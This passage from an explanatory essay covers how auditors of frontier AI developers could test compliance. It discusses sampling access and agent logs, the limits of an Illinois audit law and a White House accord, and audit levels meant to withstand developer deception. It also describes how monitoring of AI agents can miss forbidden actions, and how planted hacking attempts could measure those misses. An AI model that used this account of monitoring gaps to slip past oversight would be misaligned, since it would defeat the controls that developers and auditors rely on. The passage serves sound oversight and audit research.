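| Protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Entries in access logs | Check every entry against the list of permissions |
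| Response to safety incidents | Alerts and staff reports | Sample the alerts and follow each one forward |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Logs of agents' work | Sample for rates, search for forbidden actions |

The fourth row shows the old problem of omissions. An auditor who starts from the developer's list of incidents will find that each one received a response, but will learn nothing about the alerts that staff closed without recording them as incidents.

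The act refers to substantial compliance but sets no tolerable failure rate, so the auditor must choose one and defend it. For a developer that handles a billion requests a year, a 1 percent rate would allow 10 million failures. The developer also writes the framework the auditor tests against. It is much harder to find a record that breaks a rule to review risks "as appropriate" than one that breaks a rule requiring two named officers to sign a risk review before release.

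The act gives auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, but the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. That makes it harder to fix the population before drawing the sample. An auditor who may not copy a log can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry, and write it down. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. If the auditor may not keep even the hash, the developer could change the log undetected between visits.

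The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, which should let a reader see how large the samples were. But the developer may redact the report before publishing it or sending it to the state. DLA Piper finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version, and notes that the act doesn't define the "internal controls" the auditor must assess.

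At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies commit to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves.

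Under the accord, the outside auditor must say whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Sampling past alerts can show whether staff followed them up, but not what the monitoring missed. To test for misses, the auditor would have to plant violations, like the faults planted for the agent, and count how many the monitoring catches. The companies are supposed to prevent their models from hacking into systems without authorisation, so the planted violations could include such attempts in a closed test environment.

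### Audits that withstand deception

An auditor who samples a developer's logs assumes that the logs are genuine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor accepts most of what the developer says, and the audit takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor samples logs from training and testing, and repeats some of the developer's evaluations to check that they were run as described.

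At that second level, they write, the auditor can detect negligence and selective reporting of favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment or training runs that the company never disclosed. The auditor also has to assume that the sampled areas are representative. A random draw removes the need for that assumption within a log, because every entry has a known chance of selection, but it can't cover systems whose logs the company left off the list.

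The third level adds a comparison of totals, which Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre operator bills a developer for 50 million hours of chip time, and the training runs and services the developer disclosed account for 46 million, leaving 4 million unexplained. The reasoning is the same as in comparing the pumps sold with the pumps in stock, and it also depends on who supplies the figures. A developer that owns its data centres keeps both sets of figures. The auditor would then need something like the electricity company's meter readings, which are a much rougher guide to what the chips were doing.

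One proposal for preventing selective disclosure combines random samples of logs with protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. It would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under such a rule, PwC could not have let Evergrande's management replace 37 of 50 building sites and still approved the result.

Only the fourth level is meant to hold against a company that is actively trying to deceive. It would rely on logs that reveal any alteration, chips that can prove what software they ran, unannounced inspections, and several independently selected audit teams that don't rely on each other. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged this level infeasible at the time, and possible by late 2027 at the earliest if large investments began soon. Even then, an altered chip or an unknown flaw in the cryptography could defeat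 it.

The Illinois act forbids payment that depends on the audit's result and any financial interest between auditor and developer, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose another the next year. Brundage and colleagues worry about who pays auditors and want research on other ways to pay them, with progress by the end of 2026, before the current arrangement becomes entrenched.
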